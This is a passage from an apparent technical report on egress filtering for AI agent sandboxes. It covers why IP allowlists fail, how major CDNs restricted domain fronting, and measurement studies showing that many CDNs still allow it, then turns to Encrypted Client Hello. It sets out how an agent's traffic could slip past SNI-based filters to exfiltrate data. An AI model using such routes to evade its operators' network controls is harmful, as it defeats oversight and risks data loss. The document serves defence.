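The firewall can also block the site it is supposed to permit. This happens when the firewall looks up shop.example and stores one address, but the agent's software does its own lookup and gets another. DNS servers often give different answers to different clients, to spread the load or to send each client to a nearby server. Under Cloudflare's random scheme, two independent lookups would agree one time in 256 with the smaller pool and one time in 4,096 with the larger one. If the firewall and the agent use the same resolver, they will usually get the same stored answer until it expires. Their addresses can still differ, because the agent's software may keep an old address or the firewall may refresh late. Fayed and colleagues note that resolvers also commonly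 alter the expiry times.

The same experiment shows why no choice of addresses fixes such a rule. With a pool of one address, the rule would never break, but it would admit all 20 million hostnames. With a pool of 256, the operator could stop the failures by permitting every address in the pool, which would admit the same 20 million hostnames.

Most sites change address much less often than this. Ahmad and colleagues tracked about 850,000 domains from a network in the United States between April and August 2024, and roughly 60% never changed address. Of those that did, about 38% (15% of all the domains) changed at average intervals of under 10 hours, while more than half changed less than once every four days. A rule based on stored addresses might therefore pass a week of testing and then fail for a single package registry until the next lookup, a fault that an operator would have trouble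 tracing.

An allowlist can also leak through stale addresses. When a site stops using a cloud address, the provider may assign it to another customer. Until the firewall removes the address from its allowlist, it permits traffic to the new customer, even though that customer and the approved site never used the address at the same time.

After enough of these failures, an operator might permit the provider's entire address range. That would probably end the outages, but just as Roskomnadzor's rule blocked every customer in a range, this one would allow traffic to all of them, including any attacker who opened an account there.

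### Where address rules work

An address rule can identify a customer if that customer alone receives traffic sent to the address and keeps the address while the rule is in force. A company's own documentation server or database can meet both conditions, because the company assigns the address and decides what runs there.

An IP address can sometimes identify a single customer on a CDN if that customer's site has a dedicated address. Cloudflare's *Your IPs, your rules* describes work to let customers use their own address ranges with its CDN. A customer that owns its range can keep the same addresses for years, so allowlist rules for those addresses don't go stale.

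But an address that only one site uses in DNS may still serve other sites. If only shop.example's DNS record points to an address, a survey of DNS records will count the address as dedicated. The edge server there might still answer a request for forum.example, since it may run the same software as all the provider's other servers. Before relying on a dedicated address, an operator should confirm that the provider has tied it to one service and refuses requests to it for any other. Habib and colleagues' 0.2% comes from DNS records, so the share of sites with an exclusive address may be even smaller.

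The operator also can't make someone else's site move to a dedicated address. It might negotiate one with a supplier it pays, but a public package registry is unlikely to change its hosting for one user's firewall. Address rules are therefore most useful for services that the operator runs or has a contract for.

Cloud providers also offer private endpoints for these services. A private endpoint is an address inside the customer's private network that the provider connects to a particular service. The operator can block the sandbox's access to the public internet and permit only a few such addresses. Other customers can't take over an endpoint's address, and it doesn't change when the provider rearranges its public servers.

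An endpoint that connects to a single company database limits the agent to that database. If the endpoint connects to a provider's whole storage service, the agent may also be able to reach other customers' storage, unless the operator adds a rule restricting the endpoint to the company's own resources.

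## How Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Fastly restricted domain fronting

An operator who can't get a dedicated address for someone else's site usually filters by SNI instead. On a CDN, that works only if the CDN refuses requests whose SNI and Host header belong to different customers. Until 2018, Google and Amazon delivered such requests. Between April 2018 and March 2024, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Fastly each moved to stop this, and all except Google published the test they apply. The tests differ, and none now simply requires the SNI and Host header to match.

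### Google and Amazon in April 2018

On April 13, 2018, Tor developers noticed that domain fronting through Google had stopped working. Google said that fronting had never been a supported feature and had worked only "because of a quirk of our software stack", which a planned update had removed. It had no plans to offer fronting as a feature. CircleID's *Google ends domain fronting used by censorship tools* (2018) also reports that the digital-rights group Access Now asked Google to reconsider, saying that about a dozen "human rights-enabling technologies" relied on the company in full or in part.

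The encrypted messaging app Signal was one of the services affected, and its founder, who posts as moxie0, gave a fuller account in *A letter from Amazon* (2018). Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had been blocking Signal for a year and a half. Signal had responded by fronting through Google App Engine, so a government could stop it only by blocking google.com, which none of the four did. The method failed in Iran because Google refused App Engine requests from there, based on how it interpreted American sanctions law.

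In early 2018 several policy organisations pressed Google to change that reading. Signal's founder thinks the campaign backfired by bringing domain fronting to the attention of Google's leadership, who then discussed whether they wanted to provide "cover for sites that entire countries wished to block". A month later Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would end.

The two accounts are compatible. The quirk explains why fronting worked, but probably not why Google stopped it when it did, because Google had known about the practice since at least 2016, when it suspended meek's App Engine project. Russia's blocks of Google addresses in April 2018 are an unlikely cause. If the 30 days ran out around April 13, Google had decided by mid-March, a month before the blocks.

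Signal then looked for popular sites on CloudFront, Amazon's CDN, and chose an online shop that Amazon owned. Signal's code is public, and Amazon employees learned of the change through the discussion site Hacker News. CloudFront's general manager emailed Signal that it had no permission to use the shop's domain, and that Amazon would immediately suspend its use of CloudFront if Signal masqueraded as others by using their domains. The manager cited a term requiring customers to have the rights to any domain name or certificate they use with CloudFront, and a rule against falsifying the origin of traffic.

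Signal's founder disputed both charges, saying that Signal's CloudFront account used only its own certificate and that its users' software didn't falsify where its traffic came from. The second point seems right, since a fronted connection disguises the traffic's destination, not the sender's address. The first is weaker because Amazon's terms cover domain names as well as certificates, and Signal's plan depended on using the shop's name.

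Amazon announced a technical block a few days later, on April 27. AWS's *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* presented the change as a protection for customers, who would not want to find a stranger "masquerading as their innocent, ordinary domain". Amazon conceded that the technique can't impersonate a site to visitors. Someone who asks for shop.example still gets shop.example, and only an observer on the network is deceived. But Amazon also wrote that tools including malware use mismatched names to get around blocks at the TLS layer, which is where an allowlist that reads the SNI operates.

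The Tor Project complained in *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web* that it had received no advance notice and saw no quick fix. It moved meek's users to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but had already heard that Microsoft would soon end fronting too.

Signal's founder worried that if the large providers were now committed to "network-level visibility into the final destination of encrypted traffic flows", circumvention developers would have few options left. Operators of AI agents want that same visibility from an egress filter. But government censors read the same SNI field as those filters, so a CDN can't easily let the field mislead censors while keeping it reliable for operators.

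The four governments that had been unwilling to block google.com got what they wanted without disrupting other services. They "didn't have to do anything but wait", as moxie0 put it, because the providers stopped allowing domain fronting.

### Why a strict match was hard

Amazon had promised to block domain fronting "over the coming weeks". Almost a year later, AWS's *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront* reported that CloudFront had deployed the new code "just a short while ago". Amazon may have stopped some fronting earlier by other means, since the Tor Project had reported in 2018 that meek no longer worked on CloudFront. The later AWS post called the problem "a bigger challenge than expected". Amazon had to tell legitimate mismatches from abusive ones automatically, across its whole network, without slowing page loads.

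Signal's founder explains that Google and Amazon had built the layer that terminates TLS separately from the layer that processes requests. The first layer needed only the hostname in the SNI, and the second needed only the hostname in the Host header, so neither needed to compare the two.

Fastly describes a similar division in its network. It attaches TLS settings to pools of IP addresses and separately uses the Host header to find the service that has claimed the requested domain. To enforce a match between the SNI and the Host header, a provider with this design has to record how each connection began and keep that record available for each later request. The record has to include more than the SNI, because many mismatches are innocent.

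Most innocent mismatches between the SNI and the Host header come from connection reuse. Setting up an encrypted connection takes time, so browsers reuse open ones where they can. Suppose a browser connects to login.shop.example and receives a certificate for the wildcard name *.shop.example, which covers every name one level below shop.example. The page includes pictures from images.shop.example, which is at the same address. Because the certificate covers that name too, the browser requests the pictures over the open connection. The connection's SNI was login.shop.example, but the Host header in the new request is images.shop.example.

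A server that compared only the two strings couldn't distinguish this request from a fronted one. The behaviour is common. Browsers using HTTP/2 recognise shared certificates and reuse connections for the sites they cover, according to the Apache web server documentation quoted in *421 Misdirected Request*, a support page from the web-hosting software maker cPanel.

Mismatches also occur when a company puts its own CDN or proxy in front of a hosting service that is itself behind a CDN. The company's proxy opens a second TLS connection to the hosting service and has to set a hostname in both the SNI and the Host header. If it puts the hosting service's name in one and the visitor's original hostname in the other, the second CDN receives a mismatch from a paying customer. Adobe's *AEM solution for 421 TLS SAN mismatch errors with customer-managed CDNs* tells customers in this situation to put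 Adobe's own name in both fields. An operator's egress proxy can cause the same fault if it terminates TLS, because it also opens a second connection and has to name the destination consistently.

### What a 421 response does

The 421 Misdirected Request response lets a server refuse a mismatch without breaking legitimate traffic. According to Red Hat's *HTTP/2.0 and SNI causing incorrect responses*, the server has to return 421 when a request arrives on the wrong connection, and the client then has to open a new connection for the site it wants.

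A browser that isn't domain fronting loses a fraction of a second to a 421 response. It makes a second handshake with images.shop.example in the SNI and sends the request again. The retry also helps an egress filter, because it puts the true hostname where the filter can read it. If an agent's software requested forum.example over a connection set up for shop.example, then retried over a new connection after the 421, the new handshake would name forum.example and the filter would block it. If the software didn't retry, it would get no further. In either case, the refused request has still left the sandbox and reached the CDN, which can read it, but forum.example doesn't receive it.

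The 421 response travels inside the encrypted connection, so a proxy that terminates TLS can log it but a filter that reads only the SNI can't detect it. A burst of 421s for unrelated hostnames would be worth an alert, though connection reuse will also produce some during normal use.

Blocking domain fronting to defend against malware can also disrupt ordinary websites. In a support question, *Subdomain multi-tenancy in front door & Safari*, an Azure customer described giving each of its own clients a subdomain, with one wildcard certificate for all of them. When a visitor went from the login subdomain to a client's subdomain, the browser sometimes reused the connection, and Azure treated the request as domain fronting and returned a 421 error. Most browsers silently retried, but Safari on iPhones and Macs failed to load the page.

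### Microsoft's three years of deadlines

In March 2021, Microsoft promised in *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure* (2021) that fronting "will be stopped and prevented within Azure". It made the change because criminals were using fronting, in some cases through Azure services they had set up themselves. Microsoft acknowledged that fronting can also support "free and open communication" and called that an important consideration. It credited research by two employees, Nick Carr and Christopher Glyer, with helping to bring about the change.

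Microsoft's announcement gave no enforcement date, as Cecylia Bocovich of the Tor Project noted in messages quoted in *Microsoft announces shutting down domain fronting attempts in Azure* (Fifield, 2021). Without waiting for one, her team had set up domain fronting through Fastly by early April, using an account it already had for distributing Tor Browser updates. The setup served Snowflake, which connects people in censored countries to Tor through volunteers' computers, and Moat, which gives Tor Browser users the addresses of bridges.

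From April 29, 2022, Azure customers could ask Microsoft to block domain fronting on their services, according to a customer email reproduced in McElroy's *How to stop domain fronting on my Azure CDN* (2022). On November 8 of that year, Microsoft made the block automatic for new services on Azure Front Door, its main content delivery service, and on its own-brand CDN. Owners of older services could get the block by opening a support request, according to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022).

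Microsoft first planned to enforce the block on those older services from November 8, 2023, then from January 8, 2024. In mid-December it postponed enforcement again, to January 22, "due to customer interest and feedback" (*Delaying Domain Front Block on Azure Front Door and CDN services*, 2023). It also promised to add two fields to customers' logs by December 25 so they could check whether their own traffic had mismatched names. Some customers clearly needed the help. McElroy had asked for advice on Microsoft's public forum after receiving an email telling him to act, and a year later Hagos (2023) complained in *Take action to stop domain fronting on your application* that a similar email came without instructions.

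Azure at first blocked any request whose SNI and Host header differed. Microsoft's *General availability* (2023) announced that from September 25, 2023, Azure would allow a mismatch if the customer had added both names to the same Azure subscription, which groups a customer's services for billing and access. Microsoft cited customer feedback and security considerations for the change.

Microsoft assured customers in its December notice that the block would not affect people using compliant browsers. That is plausible under the September rule, since related subdomains will usually be in one subscription. It would have been hard to defend under the strict rule, because browsers ordinarily reuse a connection opened for one hostname to send requests to another.

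The January deadline came nearly three years after the commitment, and some fronting through Azure may have continued past it. In February 2025 the number of people using one of Snowflake's two bridges fell. Snowflake Daily Operations (2025), which raises money to run that bridge, thought the cause might be the end of fronting through Azure at the start of the month. Microsoft's notices named Azure Front Door and its own-brand CDN, so other products sold under the Azure name may have followed a different schedule. An operator who reads that "Azure blocks domain fronting" should check which product serves the allowlisted site.

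### Fastly's notice and the Snowflake bridges

Fastly emailed the Tor Project in late October 2023, and Bocovich (2023) posted the email in *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024*. Fastly said it wanted to stop "external malicious actors" from using domain fronting, and that from February 27, 2024, it would require the Host header to match a name in the TLS certificate. The Tor Project had four months' warning this time, and also received a spreadsheet of the front domains Tor's users had been connecting through.

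Fastly expected that some customers' own applications were sending mismatched names by accident, and it also meant the spreadsheet to help those customers find the mismatches before anything broke. A customer could correct the names in its code, add the missing domains to its TLS settings, or do nothing and accept the block.

Fastly also exempted existing mismatches until the certificate involved expired or the customer replaced it. For some time after the official date, the same request could therefore succeed for one customer and fail for another. Public certificates issued in early 2024 were valid for at most about 13 months, so the last exemptions should have ended by spring 2025 if Fastly applied them as described.

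Tor's operators could see the effect on Snowflake. A Snowflake user's software first contacts a broker, a server that matches the user with a volunteer. The volunteer's browser then relays the user's traffic to one of two bridges. Only the small exchange with the broker used fronting, but a user who can't reach the broker never gets a volunteer, so a failure there later reduces traffic at the bridges.

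Snowflake had a lot of traffic at risk. On January 1, 2024, it had about 40,000 simultaneous users and carried about 35 terabytes a day, according to *Snowflake bridge metrics 2023 year in review*. That averages about 400 megabytes per second.

Fronting through Fastly ended for Snowflake on March 1, three days after the announced date. In *Graphs of Snowflake bridge bandwidth since March 2024 domain fronting changes*, Fifield (2024) compared Snowflake's two bridges over the next two weeks and found that the second lost a larger share of its traffic than the first. Traffic dropped again on March 7, though he was unsure whether this was related. On the morning of March 15, the second bridge regained a large amount of bandwidth within ten minutes, and the first had a similar jump at the same time. Snowflake Daily Operations (2024) also reported that the number of users fell from March 1, perhaps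 more steeply in Russia than elsewhere.

A similar disruption the previous September had affected the second bridge more severely. The website whose name Snowflake used as its front had moved to another CDN, which couldn't route fronted requests to the broker. Fastly hadn't changed anything. The second bridge's traffic fell to about 3 megabytes per second, which Fifield (2023) called "almost nothing" in *Trying to understand multi-bridge dynamics post after Fastly/Cloudflare domain front change*. Traffic again recovered suddenly after about two weeks.

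The sudden recoveries are hard to explain by users installing updated software, which would produce a gradual recovery. A technical cause with a two-week cycle seems more likely, though Fifield didn't identify one. The bandwidth figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people the rule cut off. They show that Fastly's change affected live traffic within days of the announced date, but provide little information about other customers' names, particularly while the exemptions lasted.

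The September episode also shows operators that a site can change CDNs overnight. If shop.example moves from a CDN that refuses mismatched names to one that accepts them, its allowlist entry becomes weaker, and the operator gets no notice unless it monitors where the name resolves.

### Three rules for related names

Browsers legitimately use one connection for several domain names, so each provider needed evidence that two names belong together. Amazon and Microsoft checked whether both names belonged to the same customer account, and Fastly checked whether the same certificate covered both.

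In the version deployed by April 2019, CloudFront checks whether the AWS account that owns the certificate served at the start of the connection also owns the site named in each request. If it doesn't, CloudFront returns an HTTP 421 error. AWS wrote that this let customers use mismatched names for legitimate purposes while preventing unrelated accounts from using their domains.

The rule depends on the provider knowing which customer owns each name. In the same period, Amazon closed two gaps that could have let one customer claim another's name. If a customer deleted a site from CloudFront but left its DNS record pointing there, another customer could add the abandoned name to its own account and receive the traffic. From 2018, CloudFront checked the DNS record whenever a customer removed a name, and refused the removal if the record still pointed at the customer's site. To close the second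 gap, AWS (2019) announced on April 8, 2019, that anyone adding a name had to attach a valid certificate for it from a public certificate authority. Names that customers had added earlier kept working without one.

These measures protect an allowlist in a case where comparing names can't help. If a stranger took over images.shop.example, the SNI and the Host header would both contain the approved name.

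CloudFront's documented rule has since become more permissive. In November 2025 the documentation for Amazon's China regions, AWS's *Use custom URLs by adding alternate domain names (CNAMEs)*, still described the single-account test. By May 2026 the page listed three checks: whether the SNI equals the Host header, whether the certificate and the requested site belong to the same account, and whether the certificate covers the Host header. CloudFront rejects a request only if it fails all three. Read literally, the rule now allows a request whose certificate covers the Host header, even when the accounts differ.

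The change would help a company that runs several AWS accounts. If the retailer serves login.shop.example from one account and images.shop.example from another, and a wildcard certificate covers both, a browser that reuses its connection no longer triggers a 421. The effect on security seems minor, since whoever obtained the certificate had to prove control of every domain on it. But an operator who had relied on a strict boundary between accounts would no longer have one.

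Azure still applies its September 2023 rule. Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* adds that both names must appear in the customer's routing rules as well as belong to the same subscription. Azure answers any other mismatch with a 421 error and records it in its diagnostic logs.

According to Fastly's *TLS service options*, the Host header must match one of the certificate's Subject Alternative Names, the hostnames it covers. Otherwise the client gets a 421 error. The rule doesn't mention accounts, and it is close to what the HTTP standard already requires of origin servers.

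The rules differ in practice when the agent's software opens a connection for shop.example, which the operator has approved, and then requests something else. The table applies each documented rule to three such requests.

| Site requested over the shop.example connection | CloudFront | Azure Front Door | Fastly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's second brand, in the same account or subscription but with its own certificate | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
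| images.shop.example, in a different account or subscription but covered by the certificate served | Refused under the 2019 rule, allowed under the 2026 wording | Refused | Allowed |
| forum.example, an unrelated customer with its own account and certificate | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Google isn't in the table because its 2018 statement said only that domain fronting no longer worked, and gave no test for related names.

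### What an allowlist operator gets from each rule

Under all three rules, the CDN refuses the request for forum.example, which is the important one for data theft. An attacker who opens an account at the same CDN and hosts a site there can't receive data through a connection made in shop.example's name. To do so, the attacker would have to get a site into the retailer's account or onto its certificate, which normally means compromising the retailer.

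Even with these rules, an operator that allows one hostname may let an agent reach others that the provider considers related. For a small retailer, these may be three or four hostnames that nobody would mind an agent reaching, but for a large company they may include services the operator deliberately left off the list. For example, an operator might permit a software vendor's documentation site but not its file-sharing service, because anyone can upload files there. If the vendor keeps both in one account on a CDN that restricts fronting by account, a filter that reads only the SNI can't reliably block the file-sharing service while allowing the documentation site.

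An account can also hold sites with different owners. AWS explains how a single CloudFront configuration can serve several unrelated domain names, and a web agency might well run all its clients' sites from one account. Fastly mentions hosting companies with thousands of domains on a single service. If an approved site belongs to a customer of such a company, a rule based on accounts treats the company's other customers as the same party. Someone might only have to become a client of the agency to get inside that boundary.

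A certificate rule has a similar problem. Fastly offers certificates that cover up to 100 domains, and a wildcard can cover any number of subdomains. CDNs used to put unrelated customers on one certificate to save money and IP addresses. In *Special Service Guide Update for March 9, 2020*, Fastly told customers it planned to retire its shared certificates for connections using TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, by the end of 2020. That deadline was more than three years before Fastly began enforcing the match, so the retirement should have made the match considerably stricter.

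An advantage of the certificate rule is that outsiders can see the boundary. Anyone who connects to shop.example receives its certificate and can read the names on it. An operator can check whether the other names are acceptable before approving a site, and should check again periodically because sites replace their certificates at least once a year and often every few months. An account or subscription rule provides no such list. The operator would have to ask the site's owner which other names share the account, and a public package registry may not answer.

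The providers don't guarantee any of these boundaries to operators of egress filters. They wrote the rules for their own customers, and Microsoft loosened its rule in 2023 because customers complained. Azure's and CloudFront's documented rules have both become more permissive since their first versions, and operators filtering traffic to other people's websites had no say in either change. Anyone who depends on a provider's rule should therefore record which rule it was and when they last checked it. An operator whose own proxy terminates TLS can be stricter than any of these CDNs, because the proxy can answer every mismatch with a 421 and let well-behaved software reconnect under the right name.

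## The 2023 test of 30 content delivery networks

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Fastly are only four of the dozens of companies that run CDNs. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues tested how 30 CDNs actually behaved and found 22 open to domain fronting. That count is now more than three years old, and at least one of the 22 has since announced a block. But the researchers also found CDNs that blocked fronting on only part of their network, so an operator can't rely on a provider's general statement that it blocks domain fronting.

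### How the test worked

Subramani and colleagues tested CDNs using sites already hosted on them, whereas Fifield and colleagues had signed up as customers and registered their own domains. Subramani and colleagues took DNS records from two large academic networks and a DNS research project between March 20 and 30, 2023, and looked for aliases pointing to domains that CDNs own. This gave them 124,585 hostnames on 38 CDNs. They then used an automated browser to visit a sample of the sites and record the images, scripts and style sheets they loaded, because these files usually stay the same between requests. They found usable files on 30 of the 38 CDNs.

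For each of the 30, the researchers randomly chose up to 25 domains and tested them in pairs, with one domain as the front and the other as the target. Each test involved three requests for the same file on the target's site:

- The first named the target in both the SNI and the Host header, to get a reference copy.
- The second was the fronted request, with the front in the SNI and the target in the Host header.
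- The third named the front in both places, to check that the front's own site didn't have the same file.

A test succeeded only if the second request returned an exact copy of the reference file and the third didn't. Without the third request, a script that both sites hosted could have looked like successful fronting.

To avoid counting mismatches that providers allow on purpose, the researchers discarded pairs that belonged to the same registered domain or appeared together on a certificate. This filter would miss two brands that share an account but not a certificate. Such a pair will rarely turn up in a random draw from thousands of customers, but could turn up more often on a network with few customers.

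The test shows which site the edge server chose, but only for downloads of public files. The researchers didn't test uploads, which matter more for data theft, though a server that follows the Host header for a download probably does the same for an upload.

### What the 30 networks did

On 16 of the 30 networks, domain fronting worked for every domain tested. It worked for some domains on six networks and for none on the other eight, which included CloudFront and Cloudflare. Both had publicly opposed fronting.

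This count gives a tiny CDN the same weight as a huge one. CloudFront, which did not allow fronting, served 63% of the hostnames the researchers had collected, so the 73% of tested networks that allowed it can't have served more than 37% of the hostnames. The 37% limit is the better guide for an operator who knows only that an approved site uses some CDN. The 73% figure is more relevant if the site is on a CDN the operator has never heard of.

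The researchers found 26 CDNs that served at least one of the 10,000 most popular domains. They also found 27 CDNs that hosted a domain at least one security vendor had labelled malicious, and 11 of these hosted a domain that at least two vendors had labelled malicious. A single vendor's label can easily be wrong, but the results suggest that attackers open accounts on the same networks as respectable sites.

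The results for the eight networks where every test failed are less certain than those for the 22 where at least one succeeded. One success proves that a network allows some fronting, but failures only make it less likely. If fronting fails on 25 randomly chosen domains, up to about 11% of the network's domains could still allow it, at a 95% confidence level. With five domains, the limit rises to about 45%. The researchers had five or fewer domains for a few networks and warned that this might be too few to confirm a network-wide block.

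### Networks that blocked only some fronting

On one large network, fronting worked for 13 of the 25 domains tested. The researchers examined the 12 failures by hand and found that none of the responses came from the servers involved in the successes. On a second network, fronting worked for 15 domains and failed for two, and the failures involved a server that didn't appear in any of the successes. On a third, the outcome depended on which of the company's server domains handled the request. The researchers concluded that some of these companies had acted against fronting but hadn't managed to block it across their whole infrastructure.

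The other three partial results, which involved 11 domains, arose because the responses came from a different CDN than the one under test. These failures are not evidence about the tested networks' own rules, and all three networks may have been open throughout. The evidence for partial enforcement therefore comes from the other three networks, one of which had only two failures.

It also doesn't show why enforcement was partial. Some servers might have run newer software than others, belonged to separate products, or served customers who had asked for a stricter setting. The first explanation has some support from CDN operators, who told the researchers that only "new customers" were protected. The researchers presumed that newer infrastructure served those customers. Fastly, one of two companies they had contacted by then, said it had begun to prevent fronting by default in its newer services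 and was handling other cases individually. It introduced a network-wide rule in 2024.

How much a rule for new customers helps an allowlist depends on which customer's age the CDN considers. An approved site has usually been on its CDN for years, while an attacker's account may be a day old. If the CDN applies the rule based on the customer in the Host header, the attacker's new site can't receive fronted requests. If it uses the customer in the SNI, the old approved site still works as a front, and the rule barely helps the operator. The researchers don't report which method these companies used.

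An operator who opens two new accounts at a CDN and finds that fronting fails between them has tested only how the CDN treats new customers. Subramani and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing customers' sites.

### A larger scan from the same winter

*Assessing and Exploiting Domain Name Misinformation* (Anderson and McGrew, 2023), a larger study, also found partial enforcement. Anderson and McGrew used traffic records from about 80 sites of one multinational company, covering January 22 to February 21, 2023. They sorted web destinations into groups, paired each destination with five others chosen at random from its group, and measured how often fronting worked.

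The researchers repeated the tests with narrower and narrower groups of domains. They grouped domains first by autonomous system (a set of networks that one organisation runs), then by the CDN-owned domain in a site's DNS alias, and finally by the full hostname in that alias. For Fastly, which hadn't yet introduced its network-wide rule, fronting worked in 63% of tests in the broadest grouping and 72% in the middle one. In the narrowest grouping, it worked every time among 1,877 domains that shared one alias, but failed for some customers who had their own aliases. The 63% and 72% averages came from mixing customers who were fully open to fronting with others who were fully protected.

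Another provider blocked fronting between its own sites and its customers' sites but allowed it within each group. An attacker whose site was hosted there as a customer could therefore use another customer's name as a front, but not the provider's own well-known names. An operator who tested only the provider's main website would have wrongly concluded that an approved customer's name could not be used this way.

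The responsible company may also not own the servers. Anderson and McGrew found two businesses that hosted their customers' websites using a large cloud provider's load balancers, which distribute incoming requests. Fronting worked in every test between customers of the same business. The cloud provider's CDN had a rule against fronting, but these sites didn't use that CDN.

A few months after Microsoft began to block fronting on new Azure services, fronting still worked in about 91% of Anderson and McGrew's tests on the relevant group. They described the result as a snapshot of that policy and expected the figure to approach zero once Microsoft enforced the block on older services.

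### Where the two 2023 studies differ

Both studies found that Cloudflare blocked fronting completely. On CloudFront, Subramani and colleagues had no successes, while Anderson and McGrew had a success rate of about 2.7%.

Chance alone could explain the difference. If 2.7% of domains were open, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about half the time. Amazon may also have fixed the problem before the second measurement. In December 2022, Anderson and McGrew sent a draft to the companies they named, and Amazon used further data from the two researchers to confirm and fix a fault in CloudFront. Some of their successes may also have been false, because their scan mainly compared the length of a response with the expected length, while Subramani and colleagues required an exact copy.

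The gap is much wider for the large network where fronting worked for 13 of 25 domains. Anderson and McGrew's success rate there was between 0% and 4.4%, depending on the group. They suggested that the few domains that allowed fronting might be running unusual software.

The two teams counted different things, which probably explains part of this gap. Subramani and colleagues counted a domain as open if any test involving it succeeded, while Anderson and McGrew reported the share of all tests that succeeded. If each test has an independent 5% chance of success, a domain tested ten times has a 40% chance of being counted as open. But the 13 successes and 12 failures came from separate servers, which suggests that luck wasn't the main factor. The two teams may have sampled different parts of a very large network.

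Neither number is a good estimate of the risk from a particular approved site on that network. Each site was probably either open or closed the whole time the same servers handled it, and a network-wide average doesn't show which.

Anderson and McGrew also estimated how many popular sites could serve as fronts. They could match about 133,000 of the million most queried domains to a group they had tested, and at least 19.4% of these were usable. That is about 2.5% of the full million if every unmatched domain is assumed to be unusable. The 19.4% figure is more useful for sites on a known CDN, though the share has probably fallen since Fastly and Microsoft changed their rules.

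Some hostnames use several CDNs at once, so whether fronting works can depend on which CDN serves the request. One of the most popular names in the data was served by at least four, and two of those broadly allowed fronting. Lookups from the eastern United States and Southeast Asia led to different providers. The same allowlist entry could therefore be safe for a sandbox in one region and leak in another.

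The companies also refused requests with different status codes, mostly 421, 403 (forbidden) or 400 (bad request). An operator whose proxy logs only 421 responses will therefore miss some failed attempts at fronting.

### Measurements since 2023

*Discovering and Measuring CDNs Prone to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and colleagues, 2024) is a peer-reviewed version of the 30-network study, not a new survey. It was published at the ACM Web Conference in May 2024 with a new title and a fourth author. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cited that version in September 2024 for the same result of 22 out of 30.

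Their own preprint repeats the test on 45 CDNs, with the same three requests and up to 10 domains per network. Fronting worked on 40 of them (89%), including 26 that earlier research had not reported as open to it.

The rise from 73% to 89% doesn't show that CDNs became more permissive, because the second sample was 50% larger and included many networks that the first had not covered. Lin and colleagues also don't mention discarding pairs of related domains, so some of their successes may be mismatches that a provider allows on purpose. However, they tested only 10 domains per network, so they were more likely to miss a small opening than a team testing 25. The safest reading is that most CDNs, counted by company, still delivered some fronted requests in 2024.

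The study also covered services that resell capacity from several CDNs. One CDN had banned fronting for its own customers, but it still worked through a reseller that used the CDN's servers. A provider's published rule may therefore not cover everyone who shares its infrastructure.

Twelve providers confirmed problems that Lin and colleagues had reported to them. The problems included fronting but also failures to check that customers owned the domains they added. Six providers had made fixes and a seventh was working on one. Four accepted the findings but said they were "not responsible for how they configure them", referring to their customers' services. The last saw no direct security implications for its platform. An operator therefore can't assume that a provider will fix a problem it knows about.

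No peer-reviewed study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the fronting test across many networks. The closest recent work is *STEK Sharing is Not Caring* (Hebrok, Storm and colleagues, 2025), which studies a related problem with TLS session tickets. A session ticket is an encrypted record of a connection that the server gives the client to shorten the handshake on its next visit. Sites on a shared server may use the same key for their tickets, so the server has to make sure that a ticket from one site doesn't weaken security at another. The paper identifies six groups of providers where mistakes with tickets could let an attacker bypass the check that a client is talking to the right server. It blames "inconsistent isolation of virtual hosts", the separate sites on a shared machine. The results show that large providers were still making mistakes in keeping tenants apart in 2025,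 though they don't show how many CDNs allow fronting.

A provider's check for mismatched names also has a narrower purpose than an allowlist, because some published variants do not depend on a mismatch. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one such variant in *Domain Decoupling Attack*.

### An approved host with unknown enforcement

Suppose shop.example uses a CDN that has published no rule on fronting. Excluding CloudFront, Cloudflare and Fastly, which have public positions on fronting, the 2023 test covered 27 networks, and fronting worked on 21 of them (78%). That figure is old, and the sample may not include shop.example's CDN. But the rate is high enough that an operator who filters only by SNI should assume that allowing shop.example also allows traffic to the CDN's other customers.

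It is also safer to assume that the CDN does not enforce a match. An operator that is wrong about this has put some effort into a proxy or an internal copy that it didn't strictly need, whereas one that wrongly assumes enforcement may lose data without noticing.

Evidence about the particular site should count for more than the 78%. The full DNS alias can help, since the narrowest groups in Anderson and McGrew's data usually gave the clearest results. The operator should look it up from the region where the sandbox runs, in case the site uses several CDNs. A written answer from the provider would be better still, if it says whether the check covers old and new customers, every product, and any resellers on the same servers.

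A reply that the company "doesn't support domain fronting" answers none of this, since fronting worked at Google for years without being supported.

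## Encrypted Client Hello: when the handshake hides the hostname by design

An SNI filter works only if it can read the real SNI, even when the CDN refuses every mismatched name. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an extension to TLS 1.3, encrypts that name and shows observers one that many sites share. The IETF published it in March 2026 as RFC 9849, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), though large-scale use began in 2024.

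### How ECH hides the name

A CDN that offers ECH creates a key pair and keeps the private key on its edge servers. Each participating site publishes the public key in a DNS record, along with a "public name" that belongs to the CDN. The records for two participating sites, shop.example and forum.example, can contain the same key and the same public name, such as cdn.example.

Before connecting to shop.example, the client looks up this record and the site's address. It then writes two versions of the first handshake message, an inner one with shop.example in the SNI and an outer one with cdn.example. The client encrypts the inner message with the CDN's public key and sends it attached to the outer message.

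Anyone on the path can read the outer hostname, cdn.example. The edge server decrypts the inner message, which names shop.example, and uses it for the rest of the handshake. It answers with the certificate for shop.example, which TLS 1.3 encrypts. An observer learns which provider the client is using but not which of the sites that share the ECH key. The DNS lookup can still reveal the site, so Rescorla and colleagues say that ECH needs encrypted DNS to protect privacy effectively.

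If a client has an old key that the server can no longer use, the server completes the handshake as cdn.example and can supply a current key. The client checks the certificate for cdn.example, closes the connection before sending any request, and retries with the new key. If the server offers no new key, the client can conclude that ECH is switched off and retry with the real name unencrypted. An outsider on the network can't force that unencrypted retry without a certificate for cdn.example that the client accepts, but the owner of the client's machine can create one after installing a certificate authority on it.

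Browsers that support ECH also send a dummy ECH field, filled with random data, to sites for which they have no key. This discourages networks from blocking ECH, because a filter that rejected every message with this field would also block a lot of ordinary browsing.

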